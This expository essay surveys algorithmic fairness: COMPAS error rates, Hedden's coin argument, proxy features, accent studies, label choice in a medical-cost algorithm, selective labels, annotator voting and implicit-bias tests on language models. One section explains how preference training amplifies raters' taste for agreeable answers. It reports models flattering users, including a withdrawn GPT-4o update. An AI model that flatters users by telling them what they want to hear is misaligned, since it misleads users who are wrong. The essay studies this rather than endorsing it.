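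Some philosophers look at how a tool trades false positives against false negatives. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of these errors as prima facie evidence that someone cares less about one group. In the example, the ratio is 150 to 150 in group A and 60 to 60 in group B, so the groups don't differ on this measure. The court's adjustment equalises the error rates but changes the ratio in group B to 240 to 60, which creates the kind of disparity that Babic and Johnson King treat as evidence. Deborah Hellman also uses this ratio, but she regards a difference in it as only suggestive of unfairness, because base rates affect it as well.

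Accuracy also differs, at 70% and 88%. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone call the model unfair if group A is disadvantaged and the court could improve its predictions for group A without making those for group B unreasonably worse. The counts don't show whether either condition holds.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, objects to the common description of this as a trade-off between two kinds of fairness, because it assumes that both measures capture something important. Long argues that equal false-positive rates do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Long thinks fairness requires giving the risk and harm of errors equal weight for each group. If a wrongly high bail harms poor families more, that could justify a different threshold for them.

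### Hedden's coins

Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of the statistical measures are not necessary conditions of fairness. If he is right, an auditor can't treat an unequal rate on one of those measures as proof of unfairness, because a fair system could have one too. In his counterexample, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads using only that number. It is hard to see how an algorithm could treat the two rooms more fairly.

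For example, room A might hold ten people whose coins have a 90% chance of heads and ten whose coins have a 10% chance, while room B holds ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. The expected number of heads is ten in each room, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm predicts heads for every coin whose chance is above 50%. On average, it wrongly predicts heads for about one of the ten people in room A whose coins land tails, and about four of the ten in room B. Its predictive value is 90% in room A and 60% in room B. Selection rates are equal here, but moving a few people between rooms could change that, whereas calibration holds however people are seated.

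The false-positive rate also depends on who else is in the room. If 90 people with two-tailed coins join room B, the room's rate drops from 40% to 4%, even though the algorithm treats everyone already there as before.

Hedden accepts only calibration as necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence for different groups. Lily Hu replies that calibration doesn't guarantee that a score is the same evidence for every group. A score that is calibrated for men and women, and for Black and white people, may still mean something different for older Black women, and unless it is perfectly accurate, it will be miscalibrated for some group.

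Calibration isn't enough for fairness either, though Hedden's argument doesn't need it to be. In the abstract of a talk posted under the title *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel argues that calibration gives little guarantee of equitable decisions. For example, half of the loan applicants in a neighbourhood might have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half a 30% chance, with income showing which is which. A bank that ignores income can give everyone there a score of 0.6, which is calibrated because 60% of them would repay. If the bank lends only above 0.7, it turns down the whole neighbourhood, including the half with a 90% chance of repaying.

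Other critics question how far the coin case extends. One group, whose summary the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published, accepts that the measures are not necessary for every automated decision system. They argue, however, that Hedden's argument does not apply to most of the systems in use today, and that some measures might be necessary for those. Lazar and Stone object to letting rooms stand in for races. In the coin case, nobody's coin is worse because of how earlier generations treated people in room A. Grant adds that a disadvantaged person who would repay a loan often has no way to show it, because living in a poor neighbourhood counts as evidence against everyone there. The coin case excludes this problem by assuming that each coin has its exact chance written on it.

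Hedden's example seems to show that an auditor can't conclude a system is unfair just because its error rates differ between groups. It leaves open whether unequal error rates matter when the groups have a history and the predictions rest on partial information, as with COMPAS and nearly every hiring tool.

### Proxy features

Leaving race out of COMPAS did not make the scores independent of race. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people apply for loans in a city where 800 of the Black applicants and 200 of the white ones live in the north. A program that has no access to race but rejects everyone with a northern postcode turns down 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white ones. The postcode is a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for another.

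Programmers rarely choose such a rule on purpose. As Johnson explains, training selects whatever predicts the label most efficiently. If race predicts the label and postcode predicts race, blocking race makes postcode the next best predictor. Johnson's toy example is a program that predicts who is bad with computers. When the programmer replaces age with trust in Fox News, whose median viewer was then 65, the program still tends to put older people in the "bad" class. A person could reason in the same way without ever having thought about anyone's age.

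Features that are each only loosely related to race, such as income, first name, school and shopping habits, may together identify it quite well, so removing the strongest proxy often changes little.

The harder part of what Johnson calls the proxy problem is that the features that stand in for a group are often also the best predictors available, so removing them makes decisions less accurate. For example, a philosophy department's hiring committee might hide applicants' names and judge them by their publications. In the figures Johnson cites, women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but account for only 14–16% of published papers, so counting papers disadvantages them. If the committee ignores publications, it becomes worse at picking people who will succeed by the usual academic standards. But the history that kept women from publishing also shaped those standards, so some of the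 lost accuracy is accuracy in predicting who will fit into an unequal profession. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

One option is to put the group variable back into the model. Johnson is sympathetic to this, and Goel argues that banning the variable can hurt the people the ban is meant to protect. For instance, if women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal record, a score that ignores gender will overstate women's risk of reoffending.

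Ordinary phrasing can also be a proxy. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested language models on 100 pairs of interview questions and answers, varying the wording while keeping the content equivalent. The models systematically marked down answers that hedged, and hedging is a speech habit that can reveal a person's gender, class or region. Written dialect can have a similar effect on a model's judgements of the writer. *Invisible Filters* (2025) reports that models gave transcripts of Indian job interviews lower scores than British ones, even with identifying details removed. This is weaker evidence of unfairness because the Indian and British candidates had given different answers.

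Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that one can always separate the group from the proxy. Suppose a program learns that a degree in mathematics predicts success as a programmer. If society steers boys towards mathematics and girls away from it, they argue, then being likely to study mathematics is part of being male, and the program was using information about sex all along. Others, such as Naftali Weinberger, think one can still defend the causal account of discrimination. The disagreement affects Fabian Beigang's proposal to compare matched pairs of people who are alike in everything but race, because if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, it isn't clear what such a pair would be.

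### Accents

A program that takes speech directly also receives the speaker's accent, and the results of recent accent studies depend on what they measure. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that the leading transcription programs get Black speakers' words wrong much more often than white speakers', which can affect job interviews, reading tests and medical notes. This is a gap in error rates, and the standard is clear because a correct transcript matches what the speaker said.

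Accuracy at answering questions can be nearly equal across groups. In one set of results from *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), accuracy on English multiple-choice questions ranged only from 78.75% to 80.5% across American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy by up to 5.25 points for the same voice, a larger difference than the one between accents.

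*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) examines how helpful models' replies are, which can't be checked against an answer key. The researchers gave speech models requests in six accents of English and had a language model judge the replies. Accent explained more of the variation in scores for one model, LFM2-Audio, than for all the models pooled. LFM2-Audio's helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for Southern British, the highest-scoring accent, than for Eastern European, the lowest.

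They also compared replies in pairs. Replies to Eastern European speech won only 31.6% of their comparisons and lost more often than they won against replies to every other accent. The judge also picked the best and worst reply from each of 238 groups. It chose the reply to Eastern European speech as the worst in 52 groups and the reply to Chinese-accented speech in 45, compared with about 40 for each of the six accents if the choices were spread evenly. In a statistical model fitted to these choices, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

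These results are compatible, because a small disadvantage that is nearly always in the same direction can show up in head-to-head comparisons and still be too slight to stand out in 238 choices of best and worst. The study therefore better supports a claim of a small, consistent difference for Eastern European speakers than a claim of a large one. The difference also seems to be in helpfulness rather than respectfulness, since 88% of the paired comparisons for respectfulness were ties. A speaker would therefore have little reason to notice it.

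The COMPAS arithmetic doesn't apply here because helpfulness has no base rate. Nobody thinks that people with one accent should get worse answers to the same request, so the symmetry standard is much less controversial here than in a courtroom. Most of the doubt is about how large the gap is and how far to trust a language model to judge the answers.

### Allocation and portrayal

Courts, banks and employers allocate things that each person either gets or doesn't, while search engines and image generators mostly portray people. Safiya Noble found that results for searches such as "Black girls" consisted largely of pornography. Latanya Sweeney found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding ones to bring up something about an arrest record. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas call harm of this kind representational harm. Leaving a group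 out can also cause it, as when an image generator draws every surgeon as a man. No particular woman loses a job because of the picture, and there is no false-positive rate to calculate.

Whether a portrayal is acceptable depends on more than its accuracy, and people who disagree about it often accept the same statistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, scholars who object to the results Noble found would do so even if Black women really were overrepresented in pornography. They think a search for a group of girls should not return a demeaning stereotype of them. Similarly, if the share of women among the surgeons an image generator draws matches the real share, the generator is accurate, but someone might still reasonably want it to draw more women.

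The two kinds of harm can overlap. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was designed to reach men and women equally, but more men saw it. They attributed this to other advertisers, who pay more to reach women and had outbid it. Women were less likely to hear about a job, though nobody was refused one. If Lambrecht and Tucker are right, the cause was an advertising auction unrelated to science careers.

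### Whether the opposite of fairness is discrimination

Since some group differences are harmless and some equal treatment is unfair, Lindloff and Siegert propose treating discrimination, rather than bias, as the opposite of fairness. They imagine a model that designs a school curriculum from data on every child in the world, so it can't have a sampling bias. The model gives the same curriculum to a farmer's child in rural Asia, a physically disabled boy in suburban Africa and a selectively mute girl in urban Europe. Most people would find this unfair, and Lindloff and Siegert say the fault is discrimination, not bias.

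The example shows that representative data and equal treatment are not enough for fairness. The curriculum is unbiased by one standard, but measured by how much each child learns, it favours children close to the average. Lindloff and Siegert expect people to call it biased towards an imaginary ideal child.

Their terminology also separates the two words less than the slogan suggests, because it makes discrimination a kind of bias. They divide social bias into a bad form, discrimination, and a good form, equity, which means treating people differently because their needs differ. This is still a useful correction, because it lets someone describe extra exam time for dyslexic pupils as both fair and a deliberate bias in their favour.

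Lindloff and Siegert tell the two forms apart by asking whether a distinction is relevant to the task. Length and colour are relevant to sorting apples from cucumbers, while gender is not relevant to hiring. This test cannot assess their own curriculum, because the curriculum makes no distinctions. The curriculum's fault is that it ignores relevant differences, so the test has to cover omissions too.

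A bigger difficulty, as with the bank and ethnicity, is that a criterion can predict the outcome even though it ought not to count. The office-supply shop Staples charged lower prices online in postcodes with a competitor's store nearby, which is plainly relevant to setting prices. Those postcodes were also wealthier on average, so people in poorer areas paid more. Staples passes the test if "relevant" means commercially useful. Anyone who thinks the pricing unfair has to say that commercial usefulness is not a good enough reason, which is a moral judgement that isn't part of the test.

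Irrelevant criteria are not always discriminatory. Suppose that, by chance, a few borrowers called Jamila defaulted in a bank's training data, and the program now marks down everyone with that name. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself, but becomes one if every lender uses the same program and Jamila can't borrow anywhere. This can happen in practice. Bommasani and colleagues found that significantly more applicants in their hiring data were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

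Sometimes fairness requires ignoring a difference that everyone agrees is relevant. Passengers are not all equally likely to carry a weapon onto a plane, and airports could screen only the riskier ones. Most airports scan everyone's bags instead, and many people would consider it unfair to give low-risk groups a shorter queue. Before applying the relevance test at an airport, on a hiring committee or in a court, someone has to settle what the decision is for, which predictors people may be judged by, and who should bear the harm from mistakes.

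## Human judgements used as the truth to be learned

ProPublica and Northpointe both counted errors against recorded reoffending, which the COMPAS documentation defines as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that some arrests are mistaken and many crimes never lead to an arrest. A tool could therefore predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about who commits crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the tool will overstate that group's risk, and comparing its predictions with arrest records will not reveal the error.

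### From an aim to a label

A learning method needs a recorded answer for every example, but the aims of courts, universities and hospitals are usually vague. *Algorithmic Bias: Senses, Sources, Solutions* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) gives the example of a university that wants to predict "student success", which could mean good grades, the respect of fellow students, a prestigious employer or a high salary. The people involved often have to negotiate which definition to use, because different definitions favour different students.

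Even the choice of which year's grades to predict can matter. If minority students face extra difficulties when they arrive, first-year grades will make them look less promising than second-year grades would. A university that used forecasts of first-year grades to decide on admission or financial aid might put those students at a disadvantage, but using the same forecasts to offer extra support might help them most.

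The quality that somebody wants to know about, such as talent or need, is the construct, written here as *Y*\*. The label *Y* is what the records contain. A model's prediction *f* can miss the construct in two ways:

*f* − *Y*\* = (*f* − *Y*) + (*Y* − *Y*\*)

The first gap on the right is the model's error in reproducing the label. More data or a better learning method can reduce it. The second gap is in the records before training starts.

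Suppose mathematical talent could be scored out of 100, and a department's selectors mark men correctly but mark women 8 points too low. A man and a woman who both have a talent of 70 get marks of 70 and 62. A model that reproduces the marks without error gives the woman 62, which matches her mark but is 8 points below her talent. Engineers normally test a model on examples kept out of training, but the selectors also marked the women in those examples 8 points too low, so the model will get a perfect score.

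More data would average out random scatter in the marks, but not errors that differ systematically between groups. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by a larger amount. A million profiles would give a very precise average of the heights men claim, but that average would still be higher than their true average height.

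### Construct validity

Nobody can directly observe talent, need or helpfulness. When *Y*\* is one of these, nobody can calculate *Y* − *Y*\*, so the case for a label has to rest on indirect evidence. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea into research on algorithmic fairness, where they think people too often treat a construct, such as talent, and the number recorded for it as the same thing.

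Validity is different from reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results. Reliability is easier to check because it can be tested without knowing the true value. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year, so the scores probably reflected something other than his teaching.

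Britain's Universal Credit benefits system had a similar fault. It added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window that began when the claim was submitted. If a claimant received a monthly salary of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, the system could count it as £2,000 a month and reduce their benefit. The developers could have found the problem by moving the start date and checking whether the calculated income changed.

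A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity, each a matter of degree. One is whether the measure covers the whole construct. Income is a poor measure of socioeconomic status for a wealthy artist who earns little, because it leaves out wealth. Another is whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. The teacher Sarah Wysocki got a low effectiveness score even though her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all praised her, which is a reason to doubt the score.

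Agreement between measures is weak evidence that they are sound if they share a fault. COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with scores from other tools that also use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and someone who compared them might wrongly conclude that all the tools were sound.

These checks are harder to apply when people disagree about what the construct means. One member of an admissions committee may understand merit as what an applicant can do now, and another as what the applicant has achieved given the opportunities available. No single label can show which of them is right. Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to state which understanding they are trying to measure. They argue that disputes over definitions of fairness are also of this kind, because people who seem to disagree about formulas actually disagree about values. This seems true of the COMPAS dispute, where both sides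 accepted the numbers.

Tests of language models also try to measure constructs, such as reasoning, safety or social bias. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers should define such a construct before building a test for it, so that others can dispute the definition separately from the test. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. It found weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they measured, chose their tasks and scored the answers. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark for social bias and still be biased in the sense its users care about.

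### Medical costs as a measure of need

The best-documented case of a label that failed to measure what it was meant to is an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems try to pick the patients who will benefit most, and they assume that those are the patients with the greatest need. For *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained on and the patients' later medical records. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

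The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

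At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same access to help.

The algorithm was trained to predict total medical spending, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' later medical costs were $5,147 a year and white patients' were $4,995. By the last section's measures, the scores were close to calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for health.

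The two results differ because care for Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport, time off work or trust in doctors. A course reader, Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprints the study alongside a commentary by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who remark that treatment is by definition cheaper when people can't get it.

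Comparing average costs would not have shown this. Black patients in the study cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. Someone checking whether cost was a fair label could have concluded from those averages that, if anything, it favoured Black patients.

In the first of two estimates of the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers didn't train a new algorithm for this simulation, although people often quote these figures as the result of correcting the label. They also used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, data that no algorithm could have had in advance.

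The second experiment did change the label. The researchers trained three algorithms in the same way, again without race, and looked at the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
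| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The figures in the other columns changed much less, so a developer who looked only at overall predictive performance would have had little reason to prefer either label. Doctors, who could consider more than the score, reduced the difference only slightly.

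The number of chronic conditions is also a label, since a condition is counted only after someone diagnoses it. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits than white patients. If doctors missed more of the Black patients' illnesses, the true gap in health at equal scores would be larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions to 3.8. The study's blood tests and blood-pressure readings help, but they also depend on patients coming in.

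Even a hospital that cared only about saving money would have had a reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs, the original label. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting total costs was a reasonable choice on its face, and one could defend it by saying that the programme was partly meant to save money. But they report that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and increase some other kinds of spending, such as primary care. Predicting avoidable costs also selected more Black patients.

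The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training procedure.

Obermeyer has continued to warn about learning from medical records. In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, he said that people who are careless about the history in such records will "teach algorithms bad lessons". In a June 2026 KFF podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, he discussed how far the industry had come since his study. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, argues that health systems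 are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect such disparities. Runquist also notes that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients, so much less is known about other groups.

### Opinions recorded as outcomes

Insurers recorded costs accurately, but many labels are one person's opinion of another, such as the supervisors' ratings that some hiring algorithms predict. Fazelpour and Danks use the term "label bias" for labels that come from a biased way of measuring. If two students do equally good work but a lecturer's informal assessment favours one, the records show a difference that doesn't exist. A university that relies on the records may then create a real difference by giving the favoured student more opportunities.

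Obermeyer and colleagues also use "label bias" for their cost label, so the term covers two faults. The supervisor's rating measures the right thing but may be inaccurate, and a company could improve it by training its supervisors or hiding employees' names from them. More careful bookkeeping would not have fixed the cost label, because cost was already measured well but was the wrong thing to measure.

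It also matters whether people made the judgements specifically for training. Hellström and colleagues use the term annotator bias when people labelling examples for a dataset pass on their prejudices, and historical bias when the labels are real past decisions, such as a bank's old loan approvals. A developer can ask annotators to label the examples again with clearer instructions, but no one can redo an old loan decision with the applicant present.

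### Outcomes nobody saw

Sometimes the label is accurate but exists only for people an earlier judge selected, which researchers call the selective labels problem. MatGPT, for example, has no labels for rejected applicants.

Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. The judge notices that 100 of them have relatives in court who are ready to support them, and releases those 100. Ten of them reoffend. The judge keeps the other 100 in jail, and 50 of them would have reoffended if released. The files don't record whether relatives were in court, so a program trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk of reoffending for everyone with such a file. If the court then releases all 200 based on that prediction, 60 of them (30%) reoffend.

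A test on held-out records won't reveal the mistake, because those records also come only from people the judge released, and for them the program's 10% is exactly right. The mistake arises because the judge used information the program doesn't have to decide whom to release, and that decision determined which labels exist. The labels themselves have no measurement error here.

In this example the program is too lenient. In admissions, the error could favour the group that earlier selectors treated unfairly. Suppose that a program, unlike MatGPT, estimates how often admitted women with a given file succeed, and that the selectors admitted such women only after a brilliant interview that nobody recorded. Those women would probably do better than most women with similar files, so the program would overrate women who apply later with such files. We can't tell from past discrimination alone in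 which direction the labels are wrong.

### Goals left out of the label

A label can be accurate and complete and still cover only part of what the user wants. Fazelpour and Danks call this omitted payoff bias. For example, a program that predicts which students will get low grades lends itself to helping students one at a time. The university may also want a diverse student body, but diversity is a property of the whole group, so a label about one student's grades doesn't include it.

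Omitted goals can also distort comparisons between people and machines. A judge might release a single parent who is slightly more likely to reoffend than another defendant, because jail would leave two children without a carer. If reoffending is the only measure, that decision looks like an error, and a program that ignores the children might seem to have better judgement. The comparison is fair only if preventing crime was the judge's sole aim. Otherwise, the label measures only one of the judge's goals, and any extra risk the judge accepted for the sake of the others counts as a mistake.

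### When annotators disagree

Developers often give the same example to several annotators and keep the majority's answer as the label. Whether this makes the label better depends on why the annotators disagree.

Suppose the question is whether a photograph shows a bicycle, and each annotator carelessly gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. With five annotators working independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them make a mistake:

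10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The vote has cut the error from 20% to about 6%. With 25 annotators it would be below 0.1%.

Suppose a fifth of the population finds a certain phrase insulting and everyone else finds it harmless. If developers draw five annotators at random for each comment containing the phrase, the majority will call the comment insulting about 6% of the time. With 25 annotators, the majority will almost never do so. Labels set by majority vote therefore leave out nearly all of the minority's objections. A model trained on these labels could predict them almost perfectly, although one reader in five would find its judgements wrong.

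The vote removes noise around a correct answer for the photographs, but the comments may have no single correct answer, and there it removes information about who disagrees. If those who object mostly belong to one social group, the label is systematically wrong about how that group reacts. A developer could record the share of annotators who object, here 20%, instead of a yes or no. That keeps the disagreement, but the share still depends on whom the developer hired.

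Jacobs and Wallach mention agreement between raters but leave it out of their account of reliability because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. It has become more relevant since then because ratings are now a standard part of training language models.

### Ratings that train language models

Developers commonly train a language model on raters' choices between pairs of answers by first training a reward model, which scores each answer so that the scores predict the choices. In the usual formula, the odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B are e^(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. The label is the rater's choice, and the construct it stands for is helpfulness or something like it.

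Suppose raters compare two answers, A and B, that are equally good except that A agrees with the user's opinion, and they choose A 60% of the time. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, so A's score, *r*_A, is about 0.41 higher than B's score, *r*_B. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical treatment, this multiplies the model's original odds of giving A instead of B by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. A weak penalty can therefore greatly amplify a mild preference among raters. If the model started at even odds, β = 1 would make it agree with the user 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds would become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model would agree 98% of the time.

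Raters seem to prefer answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed data on human preferences and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that participants rated the more agreeable replies as higher in quality.

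These findings don't prove that ratings caused all of the models' agreeableness, since the models' training text also contains plenty of flattery. OpenAI provided more direct evidence in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said that this had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

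Whether such a model is biased depends on what its answers are supposed to match. If they should match the raters' choices, a model that agrees with users 60% of the time in the example is accurate, and one that agrees 98% of the time agrees too often. If they should match the truth, even a model that reproduces the raters' choices perfectly is biased, because it shares their preference for answers that agree with the user and will mislead users who are wrong.

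People's reactions are a large part of what makes an answer right when judging whether a joke is funny or a remark is hurtful, so a model that departed from them would be making a mistake. But the capital of Australia is Canberra even if a user is sure it is Sydney, no matter how many raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user.

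## Terms from human psychology applied to models

When a model behaves like a person, for example by agreeing with a user as someone eager to please would, researchers often describe the behaviour in terms that psychologists coined for people, most commonly "cognitive bias" and "implicit bias". Both terms came with theories about how people think, and those theories may not be true of a model even if it gives the same answers as a biased person.

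### Shortcuts in human judgement

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities with mental shortcuts, called heuristics, which often work but cause predictable errors. Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw on this work in *Picturing Perceptions* and define a bias as a systematic deviation from rational judgement that arises when people rely on heuristics under uncertainty.

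Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. They asked people whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people had judged how closely Linda resembled each description, which is easier than judging a probability.

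Calling this wrong answer a cognitive bias therefore assumes that people were trying to judge a probability, that they used a shortcut instead, and that the rules of probability are the right standard for their answer.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed the standard, arguing that Linda either is a bank teller or isn't, and that people may reasonably take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". When researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people make the error. In an experiment by Klaus Fiedler, the share who made it fell from 91% to 22%. Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had reported this effect themselves, and that asking about frequencies doesn't eliminate such errors.

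Gigerenzer also argued that shortcuts can be well adapted to the world. He and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and picked the city they recognised, which works because people tend to hear more about large cities. Ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate, as halving the mean of a small sample can. By Gigerenzer's standard, a shortcut is good if it gives accurate answers in the setting where people use it, even if it sometimes breaks a rule of logic.

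Tests of cognitive bias in language models mostly follow Tversky and Kahneman. The Linda problem appears widely online, so a model may have learned the right answer, and researchers need new questions. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated 30,000 tests for 30 biases and gave them to 20 models. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that 45 models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. On a question with two options, random answers would be consistent with the bias half the time, so such a percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that gives fewer biased answers also does not necessarily make better decisions (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*).

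### Explicit and implicit bias

An explicit bias is an attitude or belief about a group that someone consciously holds and could report. Mr. T, who wrote books about women's supposed lack of talent, has an explicit bias. Ms. O says she believes in equality but still finds Mary less suitable. Psychologists would look for an implicit bias in her, in this case an automatic association between women and being bad at mathematics.

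The usual test of implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. In one round, a person presses the same key for flowers and pleasant words. In another, flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Someone who sorts "tulip" faster in the first round presumably associates flowers more strongly with pleasant things. The full score also includes a contrasting category, such as insects. A test of racial bias replaces flowers and insects with racial groups.

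Psychologists have long disagreed about what the test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes two interpretations. The traditional one is that the test reveals an unconscious attitude that people can't or won't express. The other is that it reflects associations people automatically learn from their surroundings, whether or not they believe the stereotype. Either interpretation can explain why scores on implicit and explicit tests correlate only weakly.

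The first interpretation assumes a mind with an unconscious attitude. The second requires only a learner that tracks which things occur together, as language models certainly do. Even simple programs that represent words by the words that appear near them reproduce many results found in humans. Johnson cites one such program, trained on 840 billion words from the internet, that linked women's names with family and men's names with science.

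### A word test for language models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 existing tests of bias. When a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. It also disagreed overwhelmingly with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

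The researchers then replaced reaction times with a written task. For example, they gave a model a shuffled list of words, half about weddings and half about offices, and told it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is the share of one set of words that gets the stereotypical label, plus the share for the other set, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the choice was between "black" and "white", it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1.

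Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with 33,600 prompts and found stereotypical associations for 19 of 21 topics. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

A second task tested GPT-4's decisions. The model wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It was also more likely to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. The effect was weaker when the question concerned one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study a given subject, GPT-4 said yes 91% of the time for science and 100% of the time for the humanities.

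When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, each one-point rise in its association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Using a single prompt weakens this evidence, because GPT-4's word pairs were already in its context when it made the decision, and it may have been staying consistent with them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions also closely mirrored the word lists.

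The two kinds of test gave different results partly because they allowed different answers. The existing test let GPT-4 answer that it didn't have enough information, while the word task told it to choose one name or the other. But the forced choice doesn't explain why GPT-4's choices were so lopsided, since a model with no association between race and unpleasantness could have split the words evenly.

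Apsel and Jones repeated the word task on newer models, using fifteen of the stereotypes. They compared ordinary answers with answers that a model gave after writing out intermediate reasoning.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
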